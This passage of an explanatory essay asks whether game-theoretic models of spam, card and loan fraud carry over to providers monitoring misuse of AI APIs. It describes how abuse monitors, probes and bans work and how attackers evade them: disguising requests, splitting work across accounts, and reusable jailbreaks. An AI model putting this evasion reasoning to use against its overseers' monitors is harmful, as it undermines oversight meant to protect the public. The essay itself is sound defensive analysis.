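# Adversarial classification and abuse detection: does the game between fraudsters and detectors carry over to monitoring AI API misuse?

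## What a detector assumes about the people it is looking for

Adversarial classification is the study of detection when the people behind harmful cases alter them to evade the detector. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues formalised the problem for email spam in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) and noted related problems in fraud detection, computer intrusion, web search and counter-terrorism. In each field, an organisation sorts a large stream of cases into harmful and innocent and acts against the harmful ones, which gives the people behind them a reason to make their next attempts look different. Companies that sell access to AI models now run such detectors on their customers' traffic, but whether the older theory describes the people who abuse those services is an open question.

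### Building a detector from examples

Building a detector usually starts with past cases that somebody has labelled harmful or innocent. The builder turns each case into a list of measurements, called features. For a card payment, these include the amount, the hour, the shop, and how the amount compares with the cardholder's normal spending. A training algorithm then finds a rule that separates the harmful cases from the innocent ones as well as possible. The rule gives every new case a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. A flag is a decision that the case looks abusive, whether or not anyone tells the user. Before relying on the rule, the builder tests it on labelled cases that were not used in training.

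Card fraud is a standard use. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put the 2024 losses on cards issued in the EU and the wider European Economic Area at €1.329 billion. Typically, a thief uses somebody else's card number until the bank notices. One sign might be a payment less than an hour after another on a different continent, which *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) gives as an example of the rules investigators write. The investigators phone the cardholder to ask whether the payment was genuine, then enter the answer into the system as a new label.

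In electricity theft, a customer tampers with the meter so that it records less than the household uses. The supplier has to tell these false readings from the low readings of people who are frugal or on holiday. Some detectors need no labelled data. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024), for example, includes a method that searches smart-meter data for outliers.

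Customers' software sends requests to an AI company's models through its API (application programming interface), which people misuse for anything from spam to break-ins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's AI API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that the cases it publishes are its most notable ones and not typical misuse. Still, this case raises a problem for any such monitor, because the account belonged to an innocent customer but the sessions were criminal. The verdict therefore depends on whether the monitor is classifying requests, sessions or accounts.

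Detectors for AI traffic are otherwise built much like those for card fraud. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small classifiers, called probes, to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the internal numbers that Gemini already computes while processing a request, so they need very little extra computation. The team trained them on labelled prompts and used a second set to choose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, with the heaviest weight on wrongly flagging ordinary traffic. They then tested the result on a third set, and no prompt appeared in more than one set.

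Good test results carry over to live traffic only if future harmful cases resemble those in the labelled set. A fixed attacker keeps behaving as in those data, while an adaptive attacker changes behaviour in response to the detector. Let $x$ be the features of a case and $+$ the harmful class. The harmful examples in the training data are a sample from a distribution $P(x \mid +)$, which for a fixed attacker stays the same whichever classifier $C$ the provider runs. For an adaptive attacker, the distribution is $P_C(x \mid +)$, which changes with the classifier, so the catch rate measured on old cases may no longer hold. Dalvi and colleagues observed in 2004 that essentially all data-mining methods assumed the data to be independent of the detector.

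### The parts of an abuse monitor

An abuse monitor is the combination of classifiers, models and investigators that a provider uses to look for misuse of its AI service. The large providers describe similar systems, with a request classifier, an account review, an investigation if the case warrants one, and a block or ban.

The request classifier runs on every request, so it has to be cheap. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each tuned to a particular harm, over trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One way to save money is a cascade. Kramár and colleagues relied on their probe when its score was very high or very low and passed the uncertain cases to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. But such a classifier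 cannot connect separate conversations. As *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) points out, a standard monitor scores only one context (the conversation so far) at a time.

Account review combines the separate signals. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, uses classifiers to rate the severity of harmful text and images, then uses these ratings to look for patterns of use, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. If it finds signs of abuse, it may sample the customer's prompts and the model's answers. AI models review this sample by default, and employees step in where necessary, according to Microsoft's *Data privacy*. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find conduct that breaks its rules only in aggregate, such as an automated propaganda campaign.

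Investigators take the serious cases and look for abuse that the classifiers missed. They compare an account's activity with normal usage, check it against outside reports, and follow hacker forums. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model because some misuse stretches over many sessions and accounts. Human reviewers remain useful even as automated review improves, according to the same announcement, because they can tell real misuse from false alarms. Under the new scheme, a reviewer can be one of the business customer's own staff.

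The last step, a ban, can come in stages. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on access and termination, with a right of appeal. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers developers who build on its GPT-5 model, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. A developer can also attach a stable identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the others.

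### False flags, missed abuse and the base rate

A monitor can mistakenly flag innocent use or miss abuse. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more abuse but also flags more innocent use. The severity of this tradeoff depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is abusive.

Suppose a monitor checks 10 million sessions, 100 of them abusive. It catches 90% of the abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent sessions. These figures are invented, but proportions like these are typical when abuse is rare.

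| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent sessions | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. In general, with base rate $\pi$, catch rate $r$ and false-flag rate $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Raising the catch rate to 100% increases this share only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-flag rate tenfold increases it to about 8%, and making abuse ten times as common has the same effect. Abuse would then be about as common as card fraud in Cyprus, a low-fraud country where fraud made up around 0.01% of card payments by number in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

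This arithmetic is a good reason to build monitors in stages. Suppose a second reviewer looks at all 10,090 flags, clears 99% of the false ones and upholds 90% of the true ones. That leaves 81 true flags and about 100 false ones, which is few enough for people to work through. These figures are generous because they depend on the second reviewer not repeating the first stage's mistakes. In cybersecurity it often might, since a harmful prompt can look very much like a defender's ordinary question.

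False flags do more than take up reviewers' time. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel site Booking.com, lists cancelled purchases and disabled accounts among the harms to genuine users. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues add that when too many alerts prove false, investigators may start to ignore them, including the correct ones. There is little public evidence for AI services. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful ones. About 11% of appeals succeeded, equal to about 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is a false-flag rate, because some innocent users may not appeal, some bans enforce regional restrictions or other terms of service, and the figures do not include the innocent accounts that Anthropic left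 alone.

A low base rate also hides adaptation. If the abusers in the example changed tactics and the catch rate fell from 90% to 30%, the number of daily flags would fall only from about 10,090 to about 10,030, which is too small a change to notice from the volume of flags.

### Change over time, and change the detector causes

Concept drift is any change over time in the data a detector sees. Much of it is harmless. Shopping habits change with the seasons or during a pandemic, and a redesigned website changes how people click. Tax and colleagues call this natural drift and distinguish it from adversarial drift, which fraudsters produce to beat the detector. Retraining on recent data is a reasonable remedy for natural drift, which does not depend on the model, but fraudsters react to the new model, so each update can set off another change. Dalvi and colleagues raised the same objection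 to learning methods designed for concept drift, which allow the data to change over time but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself".

The two are hard to distinguish in the data. According to Tax and colleagues, adversarial drift tends to be gradual, because fraudsters do more of what works and less of what fails, while changes to a website take effect all at once. They also describe a case in between, where a company updates the fraud check at login and the mix of fraud reaching the later check at payment changes because the login check now removes different people. This can happen even if no fraudster has changed anything. So a change in observed abuse after a new detector goes live is, on its own, weak evidence that abusers have adapted.

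European payment data show how hard it is to tell whether fraudsters have adapted to a control. Since 2020, EU rules have required many payments to carry strong customer authentication, such as a code sent to the payer's phone on top of a password. The EBA finds less fraud on card payments that went through this check, and reports that newer kinds of fraud often involve exempt transactions or tricking the rightful owner into approving the payment. Fraudsters very probably shifted to these methods in response, but the methods would have made up a larger share of fraud anyway, because the check stopped older kinds of fraud and not these. Even in e-commerce, where companies have fought fraud for decades, Tax and colleagues found limited insight into how fraudsters respond.

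The Gemini work gives a hint of how differently natural shifts and attackers' adaptation affect AI monitors. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, which is a natural shift, and a better design largely fixed the problem. The same improvements did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising a prompt until it gets through. That result shows what a determined attacker can do, but not how many abusers are that determined. OpenAI evidently expects some persistence, since it asks developers to stop blocked users from opening a new account.

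### Best replies and equilibrium

Once abusers react to the detector, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In game theory, a best reply is the action that gives a player the best outcome, given the other player's action. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose a provider can review accounts one by one or, at an extra cost of 10, pool the evidence from all of them. An abuser can work from one account or, at a cost of 20, spread the job over many. Pooled review always catches the abuser, but one-by-one review misses an abuser who spreads. Abuse that succeeds is worth 100 to the abuser and costs the provider 100, and an abuser who is caught gains nothing. If the provider never pools, the abuser does best by spreading, for a net gain of 80. The provider's best reply is to pool. Spreading then wastes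 20, so the abuser returns to a single account. Pooling now wastes 10, so the provider stops, and the abuser again does best by spreading.

In the only equilibrium, both players randomize. The provider pools with probability 0.8, so spreading brings the abuser 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, the same as using one account. The abuser spreads with probability 0.1, so the provider's expected loss from not pooling, 0.1 × 100, equals the cost of pooling. Real players seldom know each other's costs this well, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable when there are many features to alter. For these reasons, Dalvi and colleagues had their players take turns.

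There are four main views on how a provider should model the attacker. One is to compute the attacker's best reply in advance and train the detector to withstand it. Card issuers mostly retrain their models on newly confirmed fraud. Electricity companies rely more on deterrence, using inspections and penalties to make theft not worth the risk. The fourth view is that a fixed attacker is a good enough model for most abuse, because few abusers change their behavior much after being flagged.

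## First view: compute the attacker's best reply in advance

An operator who knows how a detector scores cases can work out how an attacker would try to disguise a case to get past it. On the first view, the operator should do this before the attacker does, then build the detector to catch the disguised cases. Dalvi and colleagues developed this idea in full for spam filters, and later versions mostly change which side moves first.

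### What each side gains and pays

The two players in the spam game are the operator of a filter and a single attacker who represents all spammers. Each email is a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and is either harmful ($+$) or innocent ($-$). The operator chooses a classifier $C$. The attacker chooses a disguise rule $A$, which turns each harmful email $x$ into an altered email $A(x)$ and leaves innocent emails unchanged.

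Let $u_C(\text{verdict}, \text{truth})$ be the value to the operator of a verdict on one email. It is positive for correct verdicts and negative for errors. The operator also pays $V_i$ to measure feature $i$, so the operator's expected utility is

$$U_C = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_C\big(C(A(x)),\,y\big) - \sum_{i\ \text{measured}} V_i\Big].$$

Measuring a feature takes almost no compute in spam filtering, because the filter only has to look up a word. Compute would matter more for an AI service, where having a full language model review a session takes far more of it than running a small probe.

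The attacker gains $u_A$ when a harmful email passes and pays $W(x, x')$ to turn $x$ into $x'$. This cost is the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. The attacker's expected utility is

$$U_A = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_A\big(C(A(x)),\,y\big) - W\big(x, A(x)\big)\Big].$$

Disguising an attack takes effort and can also make the attack less effective. A spammer gains nothing from an email so altered that it no longer sells the product. Someone who misuses an AI model faces a similar limit, since a question reworded until it looks harmless may no longer produce a useful answer.

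### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, the standard spam filter of the time. Training one is mostly counting: how often does each word appear in spam, and how often in legitimate mail? The method is "naive" because it treats the features as independent within each class, which lets every feature make its own separate contribution to the score:

$$LO(x) = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid +)}{P(x_i \mid -)}.$$

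$LO(x)$ is the log-odds that the email is spam. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds about 2.3, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. The filter flags an email when flagging has the higher expected utility, which happens when

$$\frac{P(+ \mid x)}{P(- \mid x)} > \frac{u_C(-,-) - u_C(+,-)}{u_C(+,+) - u_C(-,+)}.$$

In one of their set-ups, a correct verdict scores 1, a missed spam email scores −1 and a false flag scores −10. The filter then flags an email only if the odds that it is spam exceed a threshold of 11/2 = 5.5, which is a probability of about 85%. If a false flag scores −1,000, the required probability rises to 99.8%.

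The gap is the amount by which an email's log-odds exceed the logarithm of this threshold. An email with a positive gap gets a flag, and to avoid the flag the attacker has to close the gap as cheaply as possible. Let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if the attacker changes feature $i$ to value $v$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\Delta_{i,v}$ be the resulting fall in the log-odds. The attacker's problem is

$$\min \sum_{i,v} W_i(x_i, v)\,\delta_{i,v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,v} \Delta_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \ge \text{gap}(x), \quad \sum_v \delta_{i,v} \le 1.$$

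This is an integer programme, because the attacker makes each change completely or not at all. Such problems can be hard to solve exactly when there are many features. Rounding the log-odds to whole steps makes this one manageable, because an algorithm can then build the lowest-cost combination one feature at a time.

The attacker uses the disguise that reduces its utility least, but only if that reduction is smaller than the gain from passing, $\Delta u_A = u_A(-,+) - u_A(+,+)$. Otherwise the attacker sends the email unchanged.

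Suppose a flagged case has a gap of 3 and passing is worth 8. The attacker can make three changes, each to a different feature.

| Change | Closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 3 |
| C | 3.5 | 9 |

Neither A nor B is enough alone. C is enough, but it costs 9 and passing is worth only 8. A and B together close 3.5 at a cost of 7, which leaves a profit of 1, so the attacker makes both changes. If the cost of A rises to 6, A and B together cost 9, the same as C, and no disguise is profitable.

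The operator could also have stopped this attacker by lowering the log threshold for flagging by 0.6. This widens the gap to 3.6, which A and B together can no longer close, but it also produces more false flags. Making A harder avoids the extra false flags, but the means of doing so, such as an identity check, may burden innocent users too.

### Correcting the filter

Once the operator knows which disguises pay, the next step is to correct the filter for them. The disguises change only one of the probabilities the filter depends on, namely how often a harmful email looks like a given $x'$. The corrected value is

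$$P_A(x' \mid +) = \sum_{x \ne x',\ A(x) = x'} P(x \mid +) \; + \; I(x')\,P(x' \mid +).$$

The first term adds up all the harmful emails that the attacker would turn into $x'$. The second covers harmful emails that look like $x'$ to begin with. $I(x')$ is 1 if the attacker would leave them alone, either because the original filter passes them or because no disguise is worth making, and 0 if the attacker would disguise them as something else. The operator then compares expected utilities as before, using the corrected probability.

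Suppose that of 1,000 harmful emails, 20 look like $x$ and 1 looks like $x'$, and that of 1,000 innocent emails, 5 look like $x'$. If harmful and innocent emails are equally common, an email that looks like $x'$ is five times as likely to be innocent as harmful. But if the attacker disguises the 20 harmful emails that look like $x$ as $x'$, then 21 harmful emails look like $x'$ for every 5 innocent ones. An operator who considers missing a harmful email as bad as flagging an innocent one should then flag $x'$.

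Adding up every possible original would take too long, so Dalvi and colleagues counted only originals that differ from $x'$ in a single feature. This gives a lower bound on the sum, and it worked well in their tests.

The correction also makes the new filter pass $x$. The attacker would disguise every harmful email that looks like $x$ and would never turn another email into $x$, so the corrected probability of seeing a harmful $x$ is zero. This helps innocent people whose mail happens to look like $x$, and Dalvi and colleagues observed that the spammer's disguises can help the operator reduce false flags. But a careless spammer who sends $x$ undisguised also gets through. An AI provider with many such abusers would have to keep the original filter running alongside the corrected one, and would then lose some of the reduction in false flags.

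### The spam test

The main test used Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails sent to the same list. Dalvi and colleagues divided the messages into ten parts and tested a filter on each part after training it on the other nine. They set the spammer's gain from each delivered email at 20 and simulated three kinds of disguise. The spammer could add at most 20 words, add at most 200 characters, or replace words with synonyms from a dictionary. Each added or replaced word reduced the gain by 1, and each added character reduced it by 0.1.

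These were the results when a false flag cost the operator 10:

| Disguise | Missed spam, ordinary filter | Missed spam, corrected filter | False flags, ordinary filter | False flags, corrected filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 2 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Adding twenty well-chosen words got every spam email past the ordinary filter. The corrected filter missed 93, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed when the spam was undisguised. Substituting synonyms helped the spammer less against the ordinary filter, but the correction also restored less of the lost detection. With a false-flag penalty of 1,000, both filters flagged email less readily. The ordinary one missed 165 undisguised spam emails, and the corrected one missed 164 of those with added words.

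These impressive figures come from a test in which the simulated spammer had exactly the costs and gains assumed by the corrected filter. The test therefore shows that the method works when the operator has guessed the attacker's situation correctly. It does not show how much protection is left when the guess is wrong, or whether real spammers choose the lowest-cost disguise. Filters trained on Ling-Spam did only marginally worse on a different collection of 1,431 emails than filters trained on that collection. This suggests that the method can handle a change of subject matter, but the operator still knew the spammer's costs.

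### Why the repeated game did not settle

The test above gives each side one move. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds. At the end of each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's verdicts and computed the best disguise against that model. The operator then corrected for the new disguise.

In the version with added words, the players never reached an equilibrium. The spammer first added words typical of legitimate mail. This made those words common in spam, so the next model no longer counted them as evidence that a message was legitimate, and the spammer switched to others. Once the first set had disappeared from spam, the following model counted it as evidence of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to it. As a result, the operator's average utility alternated between two values.

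This cycle resembles the one in the first section between pooled review and spread-out accounts, which ended only when both sides randomised. For spam, Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in the special case where every disguise either costs one unit or is impossible. But computing it requires knowing the exact probability of every possible email, which neither side knows.

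The swings may partly occur because each new model learned only from the latest round, and so lost what earlier models had learned about the first set of words. An operator who kept the older data might see smaller swings, though the experiment did not test this. The corrected filter still did much better than the ordinary one in every round. Accounting for the attacker's reply is therefore useful even without an equilibrium, but a single correction will not last.

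### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation requires each side to know the other's costs and gains, and the attacker to know the trained filter. Dalvi and colleagues considered this unlikely in practice but thought each side could make a rough guess. Most attackers have to learn about a detector by probing it. Still, some research on AI monitoring makes nearly the same assumption. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking (2026)* assumes an attacker who can send unlimited requests and knows everything about the monitoring method except a secret key. This assumption is somewhat realistic because the most widely used guard models (models that screen requests and answers) are free to download and many providers serve openly released models, so an attacker can study copies of both privately.

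Overestimating what the attacker knows is not always safe. The corrected spam filter can stop a well-informed spammer and still miss an ignorant one. An ignorant spammer may not realise that $x$ needs a disguise and may send it unchanged, and the filter passes $x$ because it was built on the assumption that a spammer would disguise it.

The original training data must also contain no disguised cases, because the operator needs it to learn what harmful cases looked like before the attacker began to react. For spam, an operator could use emails from the mid-1990s. An AI provider would have trouble finding a comparable period before attackers adapted, because people who misuse a new model may have practised on older ones.

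A third assumption is that innocent users do not react to the detector. On an AI service they very likely do. For example, a security researcher whose question triggers a refusal will probably reword it. In the invented example above, suppose 20 innocent users also change their emails from $x$ to $x'$. Then 25 innocent emails and 21 harmful ones look like $x'$, so the corrected filter is wrong about more than half of them.

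Finally, the filter judges cases one at a time. A disguise takes the effort of altering one email, and earlier emails don't affect the next verdict. Someone who splits a harmful job across many requests or accounts is playing a different game, in which each request may look innocent without any disguise. Dalvi and colleagues suggested future work on several situations relevant to AI services, including several attackers at once, attackers who also send innocent cases, and attackers who stop after being caught.

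### Who moves first

Most later work on this view uses Stackelberg games, in which one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, sees it and replies. The idea comes from economics, where a leading company might decide how much to produce before its rivals choose their own output. *Dissecting Performative Prediction (2026)*, a survey of models that change the data they are meant to predict, treats Stackelberg games as a special case. The leader's move is the choice of model, and the followers' reply is the resulting data. This reply is the distribution $P_C(x \mid +)$ of an adaptive attacker from the first section.

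*Strategic Decision Focused Learning (2026)* gives a security example. A game ranger predicts where the elephants are and commits to a patrol plan. The poachers know where the elephants really are, see the plan and go where it suits them best. A slightly more accurate forecast does not necessarily produce a better patrol plan, because the plan's value also depends on where the poachers go in response.

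The defender leads in this view, but *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) makes the attacker the leader. The operator already runs a detector when the attacker chooses a transformation $T$ that changes the distribution of harmful cases. The operator then sees the new data and retrains, so a far-sighted attacker chooses the transformation that will still be profitable after retraining.

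Let $f_b^T$ be the distribution of harmful cases after the transformation, $h_T$ the operator's best classifier against it, and $L(h_T)$ the set of cases that this classifier passes. If a transformed case $x$ is worth $g(T, x)$ to the attacker when it passes, the attacker expects to gain

$$G(T) = \int_{L(h_T)} g(T, x)\, f_b^T(x)\, dx$$

per case and picks the $T$ that makes this largest. That transformation and the operator's reply to it form an equilibrium. The integral has no simple solution, because every new $T$ changes the classifier as well as the data. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues therefore searched numerically, trying one transformation after another and retraining the classifier each time.

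Their introductory example is malware that sends spam from other people's computers. The operator flags any computer that sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker can avoid the flag by sending fewer, but would make no money by sending almost none. The operator could lower the limit, but too low a limit would flag too many ordinary users. The two sides can settle at a volume that neither wants to change. If that volume is still too high for the operator, the operator has to measure something new or make evasion more expensive.

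The calculation can therefore also help decide what to measure. A feature that separates harmful from innocent cases very well today may be useless once attackers react. Kantarcıoğlu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, compared three features in a simple simulation where harmful and innocent cases are equally common. Each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for innocent cases and on a higher value for harmful ones. The attacker's profit from a case that passes is 1, minus a penalty for each unit by which the attacker moves the feature. The overlap between the two bell curves determines each feature's starting error rate.

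| Feature | Harmful cases centred on | Penalty per unit | Error rate at the start | Error rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

Feature 3 is the best at the start and the worst in the long run, because attackers can change it without effort. Feature 1 is so hard to change that its error rate stays almost the same, but it was never very informative. Feature 2 is the best choice, although it is neither the most informative at the start nor the hardest to change. For an abuse monitor, the wording of a request is probably closest to feature 3, since rewording is easy. A verified identity or a long payment history is harder to change, but is less informative about any one request.

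The simulations by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also suggest that a penalty has to reach a certain size to work. Small penalties did little to stop the attacker, sufficiently large ones stopped him, and increases beyond that made hardly any difference. The right size depended on the feature and on how much the operator minded false positives.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected to models in which the attacker moves first. If the operator sees the attacker's change first, it only has to solve an ordinary training problem on the changed data. In practice, they argued, the operator has to commit to a filter that spammers can then test and work around. Kantarcıoğlu and Xi replied that the operator makes the first choice in their model, by deciding which features to measure and what kind of classifier to use before the game begins.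 Both orders seem partly realistic, because a provider commits to a monitor when it releases it and also retrains it after abusers have reacted.

Brückner and Scheffer then tested their filters on four collections of real email, the largest with almost 170,000 emails from a service provider between 2007 and 2010. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest emails and tested it on the later ones in date order. Their most successful Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a standard support vector machine in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. Compared with logistic regression, another common method, it did better in 57 and worse in 5.

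This is better evidence than the simulated spammer of 2004, since the later spam came from real people. But the test does not separate the spammers' reactions from ordinary concept drift, since mail also changes for other reasons. The advantage also shrank as the filters received more training data. The order of moves hardly mattered. The best Stackelberg filter won 16 comparisons and lost 14 against an earlier model in which both sides move at once. The spammer's assumed motive mattered more. A version that assumes the spammer simply wants to do the operator as much damage as possible lost to the best filter 48 times and won 9. Spammers want to make money, so a filter built for pure malice loses performance by preparing for attacks that would be unprofitable.

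### The lending case

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues applied their method to data from Lending Club, an online company that offered loans of $1,000 to $25,000. Applicants had a reason to lie. The company reliably verified what was in their credit reports, asked for proof of employment only at random, and never verified home ownership. In the model's terms, some features were hard to disguise and others took no effort.

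The dataset contained 5,850 cases with 15 features each, including income, credit score and existing debt. Good cases were loans that borrowers had repaid or were repaying on time. Bad cases included loans that borrowers had stopped repaying or were more than 30 days late on. To get enough bad cases, the researchers added applications that the company had removed from its site, and made them look riskier by lowering the credit score, tripling the debt-to-income ratio and dividing the income by three.

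They then calculated how dishonest applicants would change each feature, altered the bad cases to match, and retrained a naive Bayes classifier on the result. They assumed that a successful lie was worth the average amount requested, about $9,000.

| Scenario | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No lying | 89.95% |
| Lying is free | about 61% |
| Improving any of five credit-record features by one level costs $500 | 72.28% |

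Good and bad cases were about equally common, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The classifier therefore lost most of its value when lying was free, and a moderate cost for lying about five of the features restored a good part of it. Costs of $300, $400 and $600 gave results close to those for $500, so the lender would not have needed to know the exact cost. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues concluded that the lender did not have to prepare for the worst case, which might have forced it to charge every borrower more.

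However, the case is a forecast, not an observation of borrowers who lied. The starting accuracy also partly reflects the authors' changes to the removed applications, which made the bad cases easier to recognise. The calculation disguised one feature at a time, whereas a real applicant would want all the details to be consistent. The method is more convincing as a way to compare controls before paying for them. For instance, the lender could make lying about home ownership harder in the model and see whether verifying ownership would be worth the money. An AI provider could do the same for an identity check on new accounts.

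### Putting a price on evasion at an AI service

Han and Zhu apply the Stackelberg model to language models in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025). The defender leads by committing to a response, and the attacker follows. To use any such model, a provider still needs to know how much effort evasion takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could find out.

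A hypothetical developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past its safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests succeed. When it would have banned a member's account, it tells the member and adds a time penalty instead, because a real ban would interrupt the test. To set the size of the penalty, the developer has a second red team try to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

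The developer then asks whether this much effort would put people off. Suppose a novice with unrestricted access would make $Q$ harmful requests per day, and evading the safeguards for $r$ requests takes $E(r)$ days in total. The chance of success that this person would have had after $r/Q$ days now takes longer to reach:

$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{without safeguards}}(r/Q).$$

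If a project needs 100 requests at 10 a day, it takes 10 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 20 days, only people who are willing to spend 30 days get as far. The expected yearly harm is

$$a D \int_0^\infty p_{\text{with safeguards}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, and $f_T$ the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying.

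This is close to the rule that an attacker uses a disguise only if it costs less than the attacker gains from it. The main difference is that the spam game has one attacker with a known gain, while Clymer and colleagues allow for many people with different amounts of patience. Experts have to estimate that patience with little evidence. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false. For example, the model assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, and that people who evade the safeguards make the same requests in the same order as they would have without safeguards. A developer can, however, choose assumptions that overstate the risk. The model also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and it does not suit harms that take only a few requests.

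There is now some evidence about how much effort attackers need. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, found that for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model as to get past another released six months earlier. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, though every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. So a provider can measure the effort an attack takes and can raise it by a lot in a short time.

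Those hours differ somewhat from the effort of disguising spam, because a spammer has to disguise every email, while a universal jailbreak is reusable. Seven hours of work spread over 1,000 requests comes to about 25 seconds per request, which would deter almost nobody. The effort per request stays high only if the provider keeps making the attacker repeat the work. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper does this by banning accounts and by retraining its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Even detection that comes too late to stop one attempt therefore makes the next one take more work.

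Attackers who find one AI model too expensive to misuse can also switch to one that is cheaper to misuse. The research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that the estimated cost of reliably getting past their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. A spammer whose disguise is unprofitable has no easy alternative route to the same inbox. An AI provider that makes misuse too expensive still protects its own service, but the public may be no safer if attackers switch to another model.

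Even so, this approach suits AI services in a way it never suited spam filtering. Spam filters had many examples to learn from, and one missed email did little damage. A provider about to release a model with a dangerous new capability may have no confirmed cases of its misuse, and even the first could do unacceptable harm. But the provider can pay skilled people to attack the model before release, measure what success costs them, and add safeguards until the cost is more than most abusers are likely to pay. Errors in the estimate matter less if the margin is large. In the lending case, the results were much the same at $300 and $600, and the cost of defeating safeguards on AI models has already varied by far more than that.

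## Second view: retrain on confirmed fraud, as card issuers do

An operator can also wait for fraudsters to act, then add the confirmed cases to its training data and retrain the detector. On this view, the operator doesn't have to guess what fraudsters know or how far they would go to disguise their fraud, because every confirmed case shows what they are doing now. When the fraud changes, the operator retrains again. Some fraud always gets through before the detector is updated, so the approach suits businesses that can absorb many small losses.

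### Cloned phones

In the mid-1990s, American mobile phones broadcast two identification numbers without encryption. With fairly cheap equipment, a thief could pick up these numbers and program them into a second phone, so that its calls were billed to the first customer. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) described a detector for this fraud, called cloning, that they had built at the telephone company NYNEX. They observed that users of cloned phones constantly changed their methods in response to new detection techniques and new phone hardware. By the time analysts had tuned a detector by hand, the fraud could look quite different. The amount of fraud also varied greatly from month to month. Their solution was DC-1, a program that builds the whole detector from call records and can rebuild it when conditions change.

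DC-1 first compares the fraudulent and legitimate calls within each account, because a call from Brooklyn is normal for a customer who lives there and odd for one who lives in Boston. The comparison produces rules, such as one that flags calls made from the Bronx at night. DC-1 keeps the rules that turn up in several accounts and drops those that fit only one, because Fawcett and Provost reasoned that even if thieves cloned the same account again, the fraud would not look exactly the same.

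Each remaining rule becomes a measure of how unusual a day is for a particular customer. Over 30 days without fraud, the program records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the daily airtime that fits the rule. If a later day has airtime $a$ above the mean, the measure is

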